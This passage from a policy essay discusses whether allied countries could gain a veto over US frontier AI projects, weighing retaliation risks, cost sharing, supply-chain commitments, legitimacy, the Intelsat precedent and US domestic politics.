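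President Trump then threatened to end all US trade with Spain during a meeting with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. In *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House urged other European countries to show solidarity with Spain.

An ally that refused to let its data centres run an American model could expect similar treatment. The United States could move the work to another country, probably faster than it moved the aircraft, because it would only have to send the model over a network. It could also withhold chips, models or military protection from the ally. A veto would be much stronger if several allies had to use it together and had agreed beforehand to share the harm from any retaliation. Partly for this reason, Forethought recommends that allies form a coalition before approaching Washington.

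Even a united group of allies could not make a determined faction obey through threats alone. By the reasoning that explains India's behaviour over Tarapur, a recipient complies only if defiance would leave it worse off than complying. A faction that expects to gain lasting control of the country if it succeeds, or go to prison if it fails, has little reason to care about losing next year's chips. Allies would therefore need working switches that the faction could not quickly remove.

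### Why Washington might agree

The United States accepted Australian and Canadian consent rights over reprocessing because it did not plan to reprocess. An allied veto over frontier AI would restrict work the United States is already doing on an enormous scale, so it would need much larger benefits to accept one.

Shared cost is one possible benefit to Washington. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the eight other founders would pay 15% of that, or $150 billion. This is not very persuasive for now, because private companies are already paying. Epoch expected the industry's investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, but it doubts that computing power can keep growing at this pace for more than a few years without a dramatic change in the economy. Allied money would be worth more if private investors reached their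 limit.

Allies could also offer secure supply by promising American buyers the first chips from each new production line, expanding their factories, and refusing to sell to rivals. The United States clearly wants this kind of help. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. But Washington has obtained that cooperation without accepting a veto. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics call the wider initiative non-binding and centred on the United States. To get a veto, allies would have to offer firmer commitments than they have so far, or make the existing ones conditional on it.

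The argument from legitimacy is probably stronger. If other countries believe an American AI project could soon dominate them, they have a reason to sabotage it, steal from it or attack it first. Belfield argues that allied participation would reduce that fear, because a president could not easily prepare a surprise attack without the partners noticing. A veto would reassure other countries more than a right to be consulted would. It might also help the project recruit researchers who would refuse to build such a system for one government.

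Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global satellite communications network, is a precedent for sharing an important technology. It gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* concludes that both the United States and its allies gained more than they would have if the United States had acted alone. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for its first 15 years. Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share ownership of a technology while it leads, but weaker evidence that it would let others switch that technology off.

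Domestic politics may give the United States its best reason to accept an allied veto. A president who expects to lose the next election might fear what the other party would do with unchecked control of frontier AI. If the odds of losing are even, a president who fears the opponent's unchecked control more than he or she values having it should prefer a veto that binds them both. Members of Congress could reach the same conclusion about any president.

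An allied veto would have to fit within the constitutional limits on giving foreign governments power over American decisions. A treaty alone might not last long enough, because a later president might withdraw from it. Physical arrangements would be harder to reverse, since a new administration could not quickly move data centres back from the Netherlands or Japan, or replace millions of chips that need allied licences. The president who signed the agreement could also delay its start until after the next election, so that neither party would know at signing which of them it would restrain first.
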